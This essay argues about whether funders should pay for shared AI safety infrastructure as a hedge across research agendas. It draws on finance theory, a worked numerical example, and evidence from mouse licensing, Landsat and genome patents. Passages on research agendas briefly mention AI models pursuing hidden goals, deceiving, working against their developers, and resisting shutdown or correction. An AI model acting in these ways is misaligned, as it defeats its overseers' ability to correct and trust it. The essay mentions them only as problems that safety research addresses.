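# Shared research infrastructure as an agenda-neutral hedge in AI safety funding

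## Shared research infrastructure, its kinds and the case for funding it

AI safety is research on how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Its researchers take many different approaches, but many of them need the same software for looking inside AI models and testing them, access to the models, and computers large enough to run them. Shared infrastructure is software, model access, data or computing power provided for many research groups rather than for a single project.

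The case for funding shared research infrastructure starts from funders' uncertainty about which research agenda is right. An agenda is a line of AI safety research with its own idea of what will make AI safe, and people on different agendas disagree about how AI will develop and what could go wrong. A funder who backs one agenda may find in five years that it rested on a mistake. Funders usually reduce this risk by spreading their money over several agendas. They can also fund things that several agendas use, in the hope that these keep their value whichever agenda turns out to be right.

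AI companies have the same problem. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant for outside researchers in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it admitted that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable". It wanted some of the field's work to matter even if today's dominant methods fail to scale, so it chose the usual remedy, a broad portfolio of projects.

### Five agendas and what they assume

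Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a model. Some hope to explain completely how it works. Others, whom *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) groups under "pragmatic interpretability", settle for lightweight tools that might catch a specific problem, such as a model with a hidden goal.

Evaluations measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. This agenda has many branches, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 34 papers on testing for particular capabilities, 13 on how well models act on their own over long tasks, and 6 on knowledge useful for biological or chemical weapons.

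Scalable oversight, one of the headings in *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* (2025), is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot practically check themselves. AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers, and they design safeguards that should hold even if it is.

Theoretical alignment work is the exception, because in its purest form it needs no AI model. A mathematician can use pencil and paper to study what guarantees about a learning system are possible in principle. The 60 projects that UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI) chose for a recent funding round include work in mathematics, learning theory and economics. Some theorists do use machines, though. Resolution, a new organisation that joins researchers from UK AISI's alignment team with a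 group specialising in the mathematics of how neural networks learn, is investing heavily in automated research. Its founders expect theory to help them identify which automated work is worth pursuing.

An agenda can depend on many specific assumptions. Steering, a close relative of interpretability, means changing a model's internal state while it runs in order to change its behaviour. According to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, steering can make AI safe only if language models are not very dangerous, have not learned to pursue goals of their own, cannot easily deceive without practice, and divide the world into roughly the same concepts as humans do. Control researchers plan for the case where several of these assumptions are false.

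Research agendas are also spread unevenly across problems. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* takes a list of core problems from one school of thought and counts the agendas that address each. It counts 24 for the problem that human values are hard to specify, and 6 for the problem that an AI system with a goal has reason to resist shutdown or correction. A count of agendas is a crude measure of effort, but a funder who thinks that school might be right would want to know that so few address resistance to shutdown or correction.

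### Four kinds of infrastructure

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. When the trained model processes a text, it computes further numbers layer by layer, called activations, which change with every word while the weights stay fixed. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Other developers usually sell access through an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends text and gets text back. The access level is how much of a model a researcher can see or change, and it ranges from text output alone to the full weights.

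An interpretability library is code for reading a model's activations, and often for altering them partway through a computation to see what happens. TransformerLens is a well-known open-source example. Some groups also publish trained sparse autoencoders so that others don't have to train their own. These are small networks that split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

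An evaluation harness runs tests on AI models in a standard way, then records and scores the results. UK AISI's Inspect, open source since May 2024, is one.

Model access programs let researchers use models they could not run themselves or otherwise afford. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by a team at Northeastern University, hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers study their internal computations remotely. According to NDIF, a national service is needed because the computing these experiments require is impractical for a single institution.

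Safety-dedicated compute is computing power that its owner reserves for safety work. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, offers researchers free time on a cluster of 256 A100 chips, according to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*.

These are quite different goods economically. A software library is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. An hour on a chip is rival, because once someone has used it, nobody else can. Model access is a mix of the two, since anyone can copy published weights but every query to a hosted model uses chip time. A public good is non-rival and also hard to exclude people from, so users have little reason to pay for it. An open-source library is a public good, unlike a cluster that requires an application. A funder can therefore support a growing number of library users at almost no extra cost beyond upkeep, whereas a cluster fills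 up and someone has to decide who gets access.

### Who supplies it now

AI companies supply access to their own products, mostly in small amounts. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) sets the normal award at $1,000 in API credits. The credits cover only the company's standard models and are for research on safety topics that Anthropic considers a high priority. OpenAI also offers up to $1,000, which researchers must spend within a year; its areas of interest include interpretability, robustness, misuse and fairness. Thinking Machines Lab is a younger company, but its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, the company's model-training service, for safety research on open-weight models.

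The largest gift of computing comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reported in October 2026 that Britain would receive $50 million worth of computing a year for five years. NVIDIA says most of it will go to the wider British safety and security research community, with a share for three named academic groups. All of it is for research on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The $250 million is NVIDIA's own valuation of the donated computing.

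Governments also fund shared infrastructure. The US National Science Foundation made a $9 million grant for NDIF, which it said offered a view into the largest models that was unavailable in academia at the time. Britain built Inspect, and UK AISI set up the Alignment Project, an international fund. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round provides over £27 million for more than 60 projects. This is mostly project funding, but at the launch the UK government promised computing as well, with up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. UK AISI does not expect to run a similar program in 2026.

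Philanthropic funders have the most money to allocate, and the biggest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest based on public information and its compiler's best guesses, puts the funder's 2025 total at $400 million, based on public grants from two of its funds. Technical research alone accounted for over $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a fellowship with the funder's technical team. The bulletin's 2026 estimates for all funders add up to roughly $1.8 billion, with some double counting. None of these totals separates infrastructure from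 other grants, so its share can't be calculated from them.

Smaller non-profits combine several kinds of support. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, for instance, are hubs in San Francisco and Berlin where researchers can apply for grants, office space and computing.

Volunteers are the last group of suppliers, and their work doesn't appear in any budget. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Not all of them are strictly volunteers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, contributes because its own evaluations run on Inspect.

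### The case in five premises

Advocates of infrastructure funding tend to stress one or two of its merits. The full argument needs five premises.

1. One tool serves several agendas.
2. The tool keeps its use if the favoured agenda fails.
3. It makes possible research that nobody would otherwise do.
4. Others will not supply enough of it.
5. The gains go mainly to safety.

The first premise is that a shared tool has wide coverage, where coverage is the set of agendas the tool can serve. *From a grants economy to a gifts economy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states this premise most fully. It proposes turning a meaningful part of AI safety funding into durable tools that anyone can borrow, on the model of a tool library. It argues that a committee can choose only among the projects it sees, while one well-chosen tool can serve thousands of people on projects the funder never imagined.

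Wide coverage does not guarantee the second premise. Interpretability and steering both depend on researchers being able to make sense of a model's activations. If that proved impossible, a library that served both would lose both sets of users at once. So a tool is agenda-neutral only if it is useful to several agendas and stays useful when the one now in favour fails. The hope in the forum post is for public capacity that outlasts any particular funder's priorities. A hedge must meet a stricter condition than neutrality. It has to be most useful when the rest of the funder's spending does worst, so a tool that is equally useful in every case would be neutral but not a hedge.

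The third premise concerns the counterfactual effect, meaning the research that would not exist without the infrastructure. CAIS justifies its cluster by arguing that useful safety research often requires work with cutting-edge models, that large models are expensive to run, and that many researchers outside industry therefore cannot do advanced safety work. The forum post adds that grants go to those who already think of themselves as researchers and know how to write a proposal, while open tools might draw in people who would never have applied.

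A standard economic argument supports the fourth premise. When nobody can be excluded from using a good, each user does best to wait for somebody else to pay for it, so too little of it gets made. UK AISI reports a similar problem in practice. Serious evaluations need a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to manage calls to model providers, and computers to host models on, and every team that attempts them builds much of this from scratch. Rival goods such as chip time need a different argument, because companies can charge for them and many do. The argument has to be that safety researchers cannot afford enough chip time, or that companies ration it by their own priorities.

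The fifth premise is needed because tools for studying a model can also help people build a more powerful one. To limit this risk, CAIS's *New Project Approval Form* excludes work that improves general capabilities, even when the improvement leads to better safety. No such rule can govern how people use an open-source library. Some benefits will also go to people who work on neither safety nor more capable AI. NSF recommended NDIF partly for its value to medicine, neuroscience and linguistics, but those benefits matter more to a science agency than to a funder with a safety budget.

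### The preference for backing agendas

Many funders would rather find good people with a definite plan and pay them well. Coefficient Giving says it wants to make large bets from the start where it has high conviction. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant and nearly eighteen times what the NSF gave NDIF. Its grantmakers also recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, but this buys computing for one group at a time.

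Manifund, a platform on which individual "regrantors" distribute other people's money, defends the same preference on grounds of scale. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes giving as "hits-based", meaning that a few great successes can justify a whole program. Its leading example is a $143,000 grant in August 2023 that launched Timaeus, one of the groups now inside Resolution. The later $160 million shows that a larger funder came to agree with Manifund's regrantors, but it is still unclear whether the research will make AI safer.

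A pooled fund can lean the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has over $10 million in contributions from AI companies and philanthropists for its *AI Safety Fund*. It will spend what remains on narrowly scoped projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

Much of the disagreement is about what is in short supply. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient Giving's staff writes that tens of billions of dollars are waiting to be spent because only a tiny number of people can find and vet projects. The natural response is to hire more grantmakers, and Coefficient Giving is doing so. *From a grants economy to a gifts economy* argues that even a thousand times as many grantmakers could not spend the money well, because the talent and the ideas are missing, so funders should make tools available and see who uses them. The post concedes that someone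 still has to choose which tools to buy, and it recommends such gifts as a complement to grants.

The two approaches already overlap a little. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The firm part includes a small regranting budget, some of which Resolution plans to spend on the shared infrastructure its own researchers depend on.

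## What would make infrastructure a hedge

A funder who is unsure which agenda is right might want several things from shared infrastructure that could all loosely be called hedging. Strictly, a hedge is most valuable when the rest of the funder's spending does worst. Diversification spreads money over several agendas, an option keeps a later choice open, and a multiplier makes existing work more productive. Infrastructure is clearly a multiplier, but it is harder to say whether it also protects a funder who has backed the wrong agenda.

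### Hedges and diversification

The strict meaning of "hedge" comes from finance. *Is Gold a Safe Haven?* (Baur and McDermott, 2009) defines a strong hedge as an asset that is negatively correlated with a portfolio on average, so it tends to rise when the portfolio falls. A weak hedge is uncorrelated with the portfolio on average, so it neither offsets losses nor adds to them. A safe haven has one of these properties only in certain periods, such as a crisis. In the paper's data, the correlation between the gold price and a world stock index was 0.35 over the thirty years to March 2009, but −0.42 from September 2008 onwards, when the financial crisis was at its worst. Conversely, an asset that protects investors on average may fall in a crisis because investors sell everything at once.

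For an AI safety funder, the equivalent of the crash is the failure of its favoured agenda. A tool's popularity today, while that agenda is doing well, is therefore weak evidence of what the tool would be worth if the agenda failed.

Philanthropists can buy strict hedges, at least in theory. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2019) proposes "mission hedging", in which a foundation invests extra money in firms whose activities it opposes. A climate charity that owns oil shares would have more money in the years when oil companies prosper and do more damage. According to the American Economic Association (2019), Roth Tran got the idea from a controversy over the Gates Foundation's holdings in companies like Exxon and Shell.

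In AI, mission hedging would mean owning assets that rise in value when AI progress is fast. According to *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, a simple portfolio of this kind would have a correlation with AI progress of 0.3 at best, and under most of the assumptions tested it did worse than a good ordinary portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. It also wouldn't protect a funder against picking the wrong research agenda, since AI can advance quickly whether or not the agenda is right.

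*Hedging Grants And Donations* describes a contract that comes closer to a hedge. If the funder goes ahead with a project, it pays a counterparty $1, and the counterparty owes the funder $3 if the project fails. These terms are fair if the chance of failure is one in three. The funder receives the money only in the case where it needs it. But someone has to rule that the project has failed, and for a research agenda it isn't clear who could do that or when.

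Diversification is much easier to arrange than a hedge, because no single grant has to do well when the others do badly. In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals in 21 research areas and expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, according to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*. It starred its favourite areas and warned applicants that it would hold some others to a high bar (Open Philanthropy, 2025). Spreading money like this makes it more likely that the funder has supported the agenda that turns out to matter. However, the agendas need to fail for separate reasons, and some of them, such as interpretability and steering, could fail together.

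### Options and multipliers

An option is the right to do something later without the obligation to do it. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) showed that making an irreversible investment means giving up the option to wait and see how its benefits and costs change. Waiting can therefore be better even when benefits exceed costs, which is the usual test for investing. In their simulations, it could be best to wait until the benefits were twice the costs.

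Kogut and Kulatilaka, in *Options Thinking and Platform Investments*, use option theory to argue for spending early. A firm needs time to learn new ways of doing things, so if it builds no new capabilities, it may be unable to enter a new market when one opens. They think managers who follow short-sighted financial rules invest too little in such capabilities. A safety funder could use option theory to justify either holding its cash or building tools now so that more agendas are within reach later.

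But spending in stages creates an option only if the funder can abandon the project, as Adner and Levinthal (2004) point out in *What Is Not a Real Option*. A financial option is easy to abandon because it has an expiry date and a market price that its owner can't influence. Research has neither, so if a team misses its target, the funder learns only that this team did not succeed in this time with this money. Someone can always argue that more of both would have worked. Adner and Levinthal suggest that firms fix the goals and the deadline in advance, but they admit that a firm that sticks to its criteria may throw away promising discoveries from projects that failed at their original aim.

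Of all research infrastructure, chip time most resembles a real option. A funder can lease a cluster for a year, then give it to different researchers or let the lease lapse. A software library is harder to drop, because people come to depend on it and its maintainers can keep finding new users as the old ones leave. That adaptability accounts for much of a library's agenda-neutrality, but it also leaves the funder with no obvious point at which to stop paying. A funder that wants an option should probably write down at the start which agendas ought to be using the tool by what date, and what it will do if they aren't.

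Economists call large-scale multipliers, such as the steam engine, electricity and microelectronics, general-purpose technologies. Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* models growth driven by a series of them. In the model, growth starts in earnest only after people have developed enough other things that work with the new technology. Until then, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. A research tool would first need trained users, tutorials and experiments designed around it. The delay should be shorter than for electricity because a research tool is much smaller in scale, but a funder shouldn't expect it to be zero.

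### A worked example

This example, with invented numbers, shows how these ideas can differ. Suppose that exactly one of three agendas, A, B and C, matters, and that work on the other two will be worthless. The funder gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. The field already spends 30 units on A, 20 on B and 10 on C, and output equals spending. The expected value of existing work is then 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 23.

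If the funder spends its ten additional units on A, it adds 10 with probability 0.5, for an expected value of 5. Suppose it instead spends them on infrastructure that raises the productivity of all existing work by a share g. This adds 30g if A matters, 20g if B does and 10g if C does, for an expected value of 23g. Infrastructure therefore matches the bet on A when g is 5/23, or about 22%.

If the infrastructure cannot serve C, the expected value is 21g and the break-even point is about 24%. Dropping C barely changes the expected value because C is both small and unlikely. A funder who looks only at expected value would therefore hardly notice that the infrastructure was useless in the case where the field is weakest.

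A third option is to hold the ten units in a cash reserve until the funder knows which agenda matters, then spend them all on that one. Suppose money spent that late is worth half as much, so the reserve adds 5 in every case. The table also includes ten units for C, the neglected agenda.

| Use of ten units (invented numbers) | Added if A matters | Added if B matters | Added if C matters | Expected value |
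|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Infrastructure serving all three, g about 22% | 6.5 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Infrastructure serving A and B, g about 24% | 7.1 | 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Cash reserve | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Money for C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The payoff from infrastructure that serves all three agendas varies much less than the payoff from betting on A. Infrastructure always adds something, but it adds most where the field is already strongest. Without the extra money, output is 30 in the best case and 10 in the worst, a gap of 20. Infrastructure widens the gap to about 24. The cash reserve leaves it at 20, which makes the reserve a weak hedge. Funding C is the only strong hedge in the table. It cuts the gap to 10, but its expected value is 3 units lower than that of backing A.

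Infrastructure here has the same effect as a rise in the whole field's budget. If the funder divided its ten units among the three agendas in proportion to their current funding, each would grow by a sixth, which is what infrastructure with a g of about 17% would achieve. So a funder who would otherwise have topped up every agenda should prefer infrastructure if g is above about 17%, a lower threshold than 22%.

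A funder who only wants the highest expected value has no reason to care about the spread if output is proportional to spending. The spread matters if returns diminish, so that the first few units of useful work are worth more than later ones. If, for example, going from 10 units to 15 is worth as much as going from 20 to 30, infrastructure needs a g of only about 15% to match the bet on A, but about 25% to match the cash reserve. Diminishing returns therefore favor infrastructure over a single bet, but cash over infrastructure.

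### The amplification objection

The most serious objection to calling infrastructure a hedge is that it amplifies whatever the field is already doing. Suppose the field does four times as much work on one problem as on another. A tool that made all this work 20% more productive would add four times as much output on the first problem as on the second, widening the gap between them.

This is no problem for a funder that thinks the field has its priorities roughly right. The worked example favors infrastructure because the field's spending in it is nearly proportional to the funder's own probabilities. If the spending were reversed, with 10 units on A and 30 on C, existing work would have an expected value of only 17, and the break-even g would rise to 29%. A funder that disagrees with the field therefore has less reason to fund tools that help everyone and more reason to fund the agenda it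 thinks others have missed.

Cheap tools speed up existing work, but they also let newcomers start on neglected agendas, which is part of the case *From a grants economy to a gifts economy* makes for lending tools. In the example, suppose the infrastructure also attracts newcomers who do n units of work on C. It now adds 30g if A matters and 10g + n if C matters, so it adds more in C's case only if n is greater than 20g. With g at 22%, the newcomers would have to do more than 4.3 units of work, over 40% of everything the field now does on C. If some newcomers choose A instead, the work newcomers do on C has to exceed the work they do on A by that same margin.

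That could happen, but only under three conditions. People would have to be staying out of C because of the cost of tools, rather than a shortage of ideas, mentors or salaries. Tool costs clearly aren't the main obstacle for theoretical work that needs little computing. The tools would also have to suit C's questions, although their builders will naturally design for existing users. And newcomers would have to choose C even though A offers more colleagues and more published work to build on. Evidence from other sciences on how newcomers respond to cheaper tools is relevant here, and arithmetic can't replace it.

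A funder can deliberately support a neglected agenda by paying for tool adaptations, tutorials or computing time for it. This would combine a multiplier with some money for that agenda, and most of the hedge would come from that money.

### Holding cash instead

The cash reserve did well in the example because of two convenient assumptions: the funder learns which agenda matters, and its money is still worth half as much by then. The reserve beats the bet on A whenever late money keeps more than half its value, because A's probability of being right is one half. If the funder might never learn which agenda matters, the reserve is worth less.

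People disagree widely about how much saved money will be worth later. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that it will be worth far more. He thinks philanthropists who invest now could plausibly see returns of ten to a hundred times. He would spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion, a period when AI progress accelerates sharply because AI systems are improving AI. By then, he argues, AI workers could replace human ones, so difficulty hiring would no longer hold organisations back.

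According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be more like 30–50%. Carol N, who wrote the post, points out that many future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies and will get the same returns. In her example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. If it waits for the money to grow tenfold, it will have $10 billion, but that will be only 1% of the trillion dollars donors then give each year. If a donor's impact is proportional to its share of all funding, waiting reduces that impact by 98%.

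That model probably overstates the loss for research. An experiment yields the same result however much other donors spend elsewhere, and share of funding seems a better measure of influence than of knowledge. But other donors will already have funded the best experiments, so some of the loss is real.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled the best spending schedule and tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate was at most 3%. Their result counts against hoarding, but it leaves room for a substantial reserve, since even at 35% a year about two-thirds of the capital would remain after the first year.

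MacAskill and Carol N come closest to agreeing on spending money now to make later giving more effective. MacAskill expects this to look better in many cases than either ordinary giving or saving. Carol N partly agrees but thinks ordinary giving already has much of the same effect, because new organisations need calendar time to work out what to do and to earn trust. Infrastructure could belong in this category, since a tool that is ready in advance also makes money held in reserve more productive. The case for infrastructure therefore gets stronger as the amount of uncommitted money grows. If other funders in the worked example hold a reserve of ten units and will spend it on researchers who use the shared tools, the expected value of the work that the tools multiply rises from 23 to 28, and the break-even g falls from 22% to about 18%.

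### Cases that infrastructure cannot cover

A tool is worthless if every agenda it serves turns out to be worthless. Suppose there is a 20% chance that none of A, B and C matters, and the funder scales its other probabilities down to match. The expected value of the bet on A falls from 5 to 4, and infrastructure with a g of 22% falls by the same amount, so it gives no more protection here than the single bet does. The reserve still adds 5 if the funder can find a new agenda that works and spend the money on it, but it may not find one.

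The other difficulty is that powerful AI may arrive before researchers have learned to use a tool, in which case the money spent on it produces nothing. If there is a one-in-three chance of this, and funding an existing team on A produces results immediately, the break-even g rises from 22% to about 33%.

A reserve can also come too late. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that more capital may not be useful by 2028 or 2029, because new people, credible institutions and working organisations take time to develop. MacAskill has a similar worry about his own argument, that good large-scale giving may depend on learning from successive real-world attempts, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. A funder who expects little time should favour tools researchers already use over new ones they would first have to learn.

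## How to tell whether infrastructure enabled research: evidence from other sciences

In the worked example, the case for infrastructure depended on g, the share by which it raises the output of existing work. A real funder has to estimate g. Infrastructure projects usually report how many people use them or how many papers those people write, as the Center for AI Safety does for its cluster. Neither number helps much, because neither measures the counterfactual effect, the research that would not exist without the infrastructure.

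### What counts of users and papers miss

Suppose researchers using a free cluster publish 100 papers in a year (the numbers are invented). Without the cluster, they would have rented chips elsewhere for 70 of these papers and got the same results. For another 20, they would have run smaller experiments and learned less. They would not have written the last 10, but might have written six papers on something cheaper. In that case, the cluster added four papers, improved 20, changed the subject of six and saved the researchers money on the other 70. A funder that divides its grant by 100 to get a cost per paper would be giving the cluster full credit for many papers that would have been written anyway.

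The effect of the grant can be smaller than the effect of the cluster. If a company or another donor would have paid for the same cluster a year later, the grant only made it available a year earlier.

Counts also mislead because good groups choose good tools, and laboratory mice show how large this problem can be. A biologist who uses a kind of mouse with altered genes normally cites the paper that first described it. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compiled citations to over 2,000 such papers. Papers on knock-out mice, which lack a particular gene and were cheaply available to everyone, got about 21 citations a year. Papers on Onco mice, which carry added genes that make them prone to cancer and came with a restrictive licence until 1999, got about 12. This difference is not a reliable measure of how much openness raises use, because papers on mice with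 natural mutations, which were just as available as knock-out mice, got only 4.

Citations can understate use too. Biobanks store human samples and medical data for other researchers. *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies* (Dorantes Gilardi et al., 2025) found that on average 41.1% of articles did not cite any of the biobank's reference papers. Software libraries probably have the same problem, since people can use them without citing them.

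### Designs that do better

The most reliable method is to allocate access at random. If a cluster has more suitable applicants than places, its owner can draw lots among them and later compare the winners' work with the losers'. On average the two groups will be equally talented and motivated, so a large difference in their work is probably due to access.

Owners of infrastructure rarely want to do this, so economists look for sudden changes in access that users neither caused nor expected. They compare the affected tools with similar tools whose access terms stayed the same. Suppose citations to newly opened mice rise from 10 to 15 a year, while citations to a comparison group rise from 20 to 24. Citations to the comparison group grew by 20%, so without the change, citations to the opened mice should have reached 12. They reached 15, so the estimated effect of openness is a 25% increase.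 This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any constant difference in quality between the groups, but it assumes that citations to both would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

A matched comparison is weaker. It pairs each user of a tool with a non-user in the same field with a similar budget and publication record, but it can't account for unrecorded differences between them. Someone who applies for time on a computing cluster may already have a good idea that needs it, and that person would probably have done better than the non-user anyway.

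### What happened when access got cheaper

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on Onco mice and on Cre-lox mice, in which scientists can switch off a gene in a particular organ. DuPont's licence required annual reports on experiments, limited the sharing of mice between colleagues and gave DuPont revenue from any commercial application. Scientists could try to make their own mice, but this took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements that gave academics a simple, free licence instead. Access to knock-out mice and natural mutants didn't change, so Murray and colleagues used those as the comparison group.

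Only 130 of the 2,171 mice in the sample were Cre-lox or Onco mice. After allowing about two years for new work to reach print, Murray and colleagues found that citations to these mice were 30% higher than expected from the comparison group's trend. The effect was 22% in the first three years after that two-year lag and 43% in later years. It was 47% for Cre-lox mice and 27% for Onco mice. Many scientists had already been getting Onco mice from colleagues or from a non-profit repository that distributed them in defiance of DuPont.

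Newcomers did most of the additional work. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%, compared with a statistically insignificant 13% for those who had. Subject keywords that had never appeared in work on that mouse rose by 26%, while familiar keywords did not rise. Fewer new keywords normally appear as a line of research ages, and this decline continued for knock-out mice, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). The 2016 version of *Of Mice and Academics* found no decline in the creation of new mice, which cheaper access could in theory have discouraged by making it less profitable.

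The effect also depended on which restriction the NIH had removed. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and opening access to them more than doubled citations in basic-research journals but had no effect in applied ones. Scientists could already get Onco mice, but DuPont had a claim on commercial results. When that claim ended, citations in applied journals rose by 57%, with no significant change in basic-research journals.

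This is strong evidence that access changes what scientists use, but much weaker evidence that it increases research overall. Murray and colleagues think that scientists deterred by the licence did other projects instead, so the agreements must have moved some work from one mouse to another. The opened mice were such a small part of the sample that even if every additional citation had displaced one in the comparison group, that group's citations would have fallen by only about 1%, too little to notice.

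The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of g. Even if all the additional citations were for work that would not otherwise have existed, g would be only about 1%, because they came to about that share of citations to all the mice in the sample. That is far below the 22% needed in the worked example, but the infrastructure in that example cost a sixth as much as the field's existing work, and the NIH agreements were surely far cheaper. A funder can't take the 30% as an estimate of g, because it is the effect on one set of tools rather than on a field.

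Research on other kinds of infrastructure also finds benefits from open access. Biological resource centres are government-funded collections that supply living materials to scientists, and MIT News' *Research goes viral* compares them to libraries. The most important discoveries are more likely to end up in such a centre, so a simple comparison would overstate the centre's effect on later research. *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, by Furman and Stern, addresses this by comparing follow-on research before and after materials moved between institutions for reasons unrelated to their importance. Murray and colleagues describe the estimated effect as positive and significant. The centres also certify what they distribute, so part of the benefit may come from scientists trusting the materials rather than from lower costs.

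Genetics provides a test in the opposite direction, because a company temporarily restricted access. Around 2000, the private firm Celera and the public Human Genome Project were both sequencing human genes. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* explains that they used different methods, so Celera sequenced some genes first and the public project sequenced others first. Celera's intellectual property rights over a gene lasted only until the public project sequenced it again, which took at most two years. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that these rights reduced later research and product development on Celera's genes by 20 to 30%. The reduction persisted after the genes became public, so a delay in opening a tool may hold back research even after the tool is open, presumably because scientists build on whatever they started with.

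The best evidence on newcomers comes from Landsat, a NASA satellite program that has photographed the Earth since 1972. A private company ran it from 1985, charged $4,400 per image and banned users from sharing images. In 1995 the US government took it back, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed free sharing. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, calculate that a typical study of change in three places needed at least six images, so its data cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000 even without sharing.

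Nagaraj and colleagues matched about 24,000 publications to the places each one covered. Their comparison group was areas that had few good images by 1985 because of clouds and technical errors, since cheaper data should make less difference there. Relative to these areas, publications about well-photographed areas tripled after 1995, and highly cited publications increased sixfold. The starting numbers were tiny, however. The chance that a given area had any publication in a given year averaged under 5%, and it rose by about half.

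Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited disproportionately from Landsat. The newcomers also tended to introduce new topics and to study neglected regions near where they lived. In the worked example, infrastructure helped the neglected agenda most only if enough newcomers chose it. Landsat's newcomers did choose neglected regions, but they had a personal reason to care about them.

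Nagaraj and colleagues also cite research in which scientists needed experience and other resources to turn access into publications. The private operator of Landsat had put considerable effort into marketing the data. A funder who makes a tool free but stops telling people about it or teaching them to use it could lose some of the benefit.

### The streetlight effect

Shared data can also narrow research. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen even when everyone is rational and the data are accurate. The effect is named after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Nagaraj, who led the Landsat study, is also a coauthor of this paper.

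A small example based on numbers in their paper shows the mechanism. Five researchers choose among five projects in each of two years, and several can work on the same project without interfering with each other. One project is known to be worth 6 a year to anyone who works on it. Each of the other four has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being a breakthrough worth 15, so an unknown project is worth 3.6 on average. Everyone sees the results after the first year.

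If nobody knows which project is the decent one, the researchers spread out and try all five. There is a 59% chance that one of them finds a breakthrough. In the second year, they all move to the best project they have found. Each gets 15.4 on average over the two years.

Now suppose everyone knows about the decent project from the start. A researcher who tries another one gives up 2.4 in the first year. They have a 20% chance of finding a breakthrough, which would be worth an additional 9 in the second year, so the expected gain is 1.8. Since that is less than 2.4, each researcher sensibly picks the decent project. Each gets 12, and nobody finds a breakthrough.

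The knowledge itself does no harm, because if four of the researchers explored anyway, they would do just as well as before. They don't explore because whoever does bears the whole cost while all five share the benefit. If just one explored, that person would lose 0.6 but the group as a whole would gain 6.6. A funder could fix part of the problem by paying one researcher slightly more than 0.6 to look elsewhere.

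Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the theory on 180 people, mostly students, who searched for gems hidden in five mountains. When the experimenters revealed a medium-value gem at the start, the share of hidden mountains that groups explored fell by 38.6 percentage points. These groups were 56% less likely to find a diamond in rounds that had one, and they earned about 5% less than groups that started with no information. Revealing a low-value gem made no significant difference.

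The same pattern appears in research on the genetic causes of disease. In 1982 scientists found a moderately promising gene for Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and much of the later work concentrated on it. They did not find the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, had produced only weak leads, so scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

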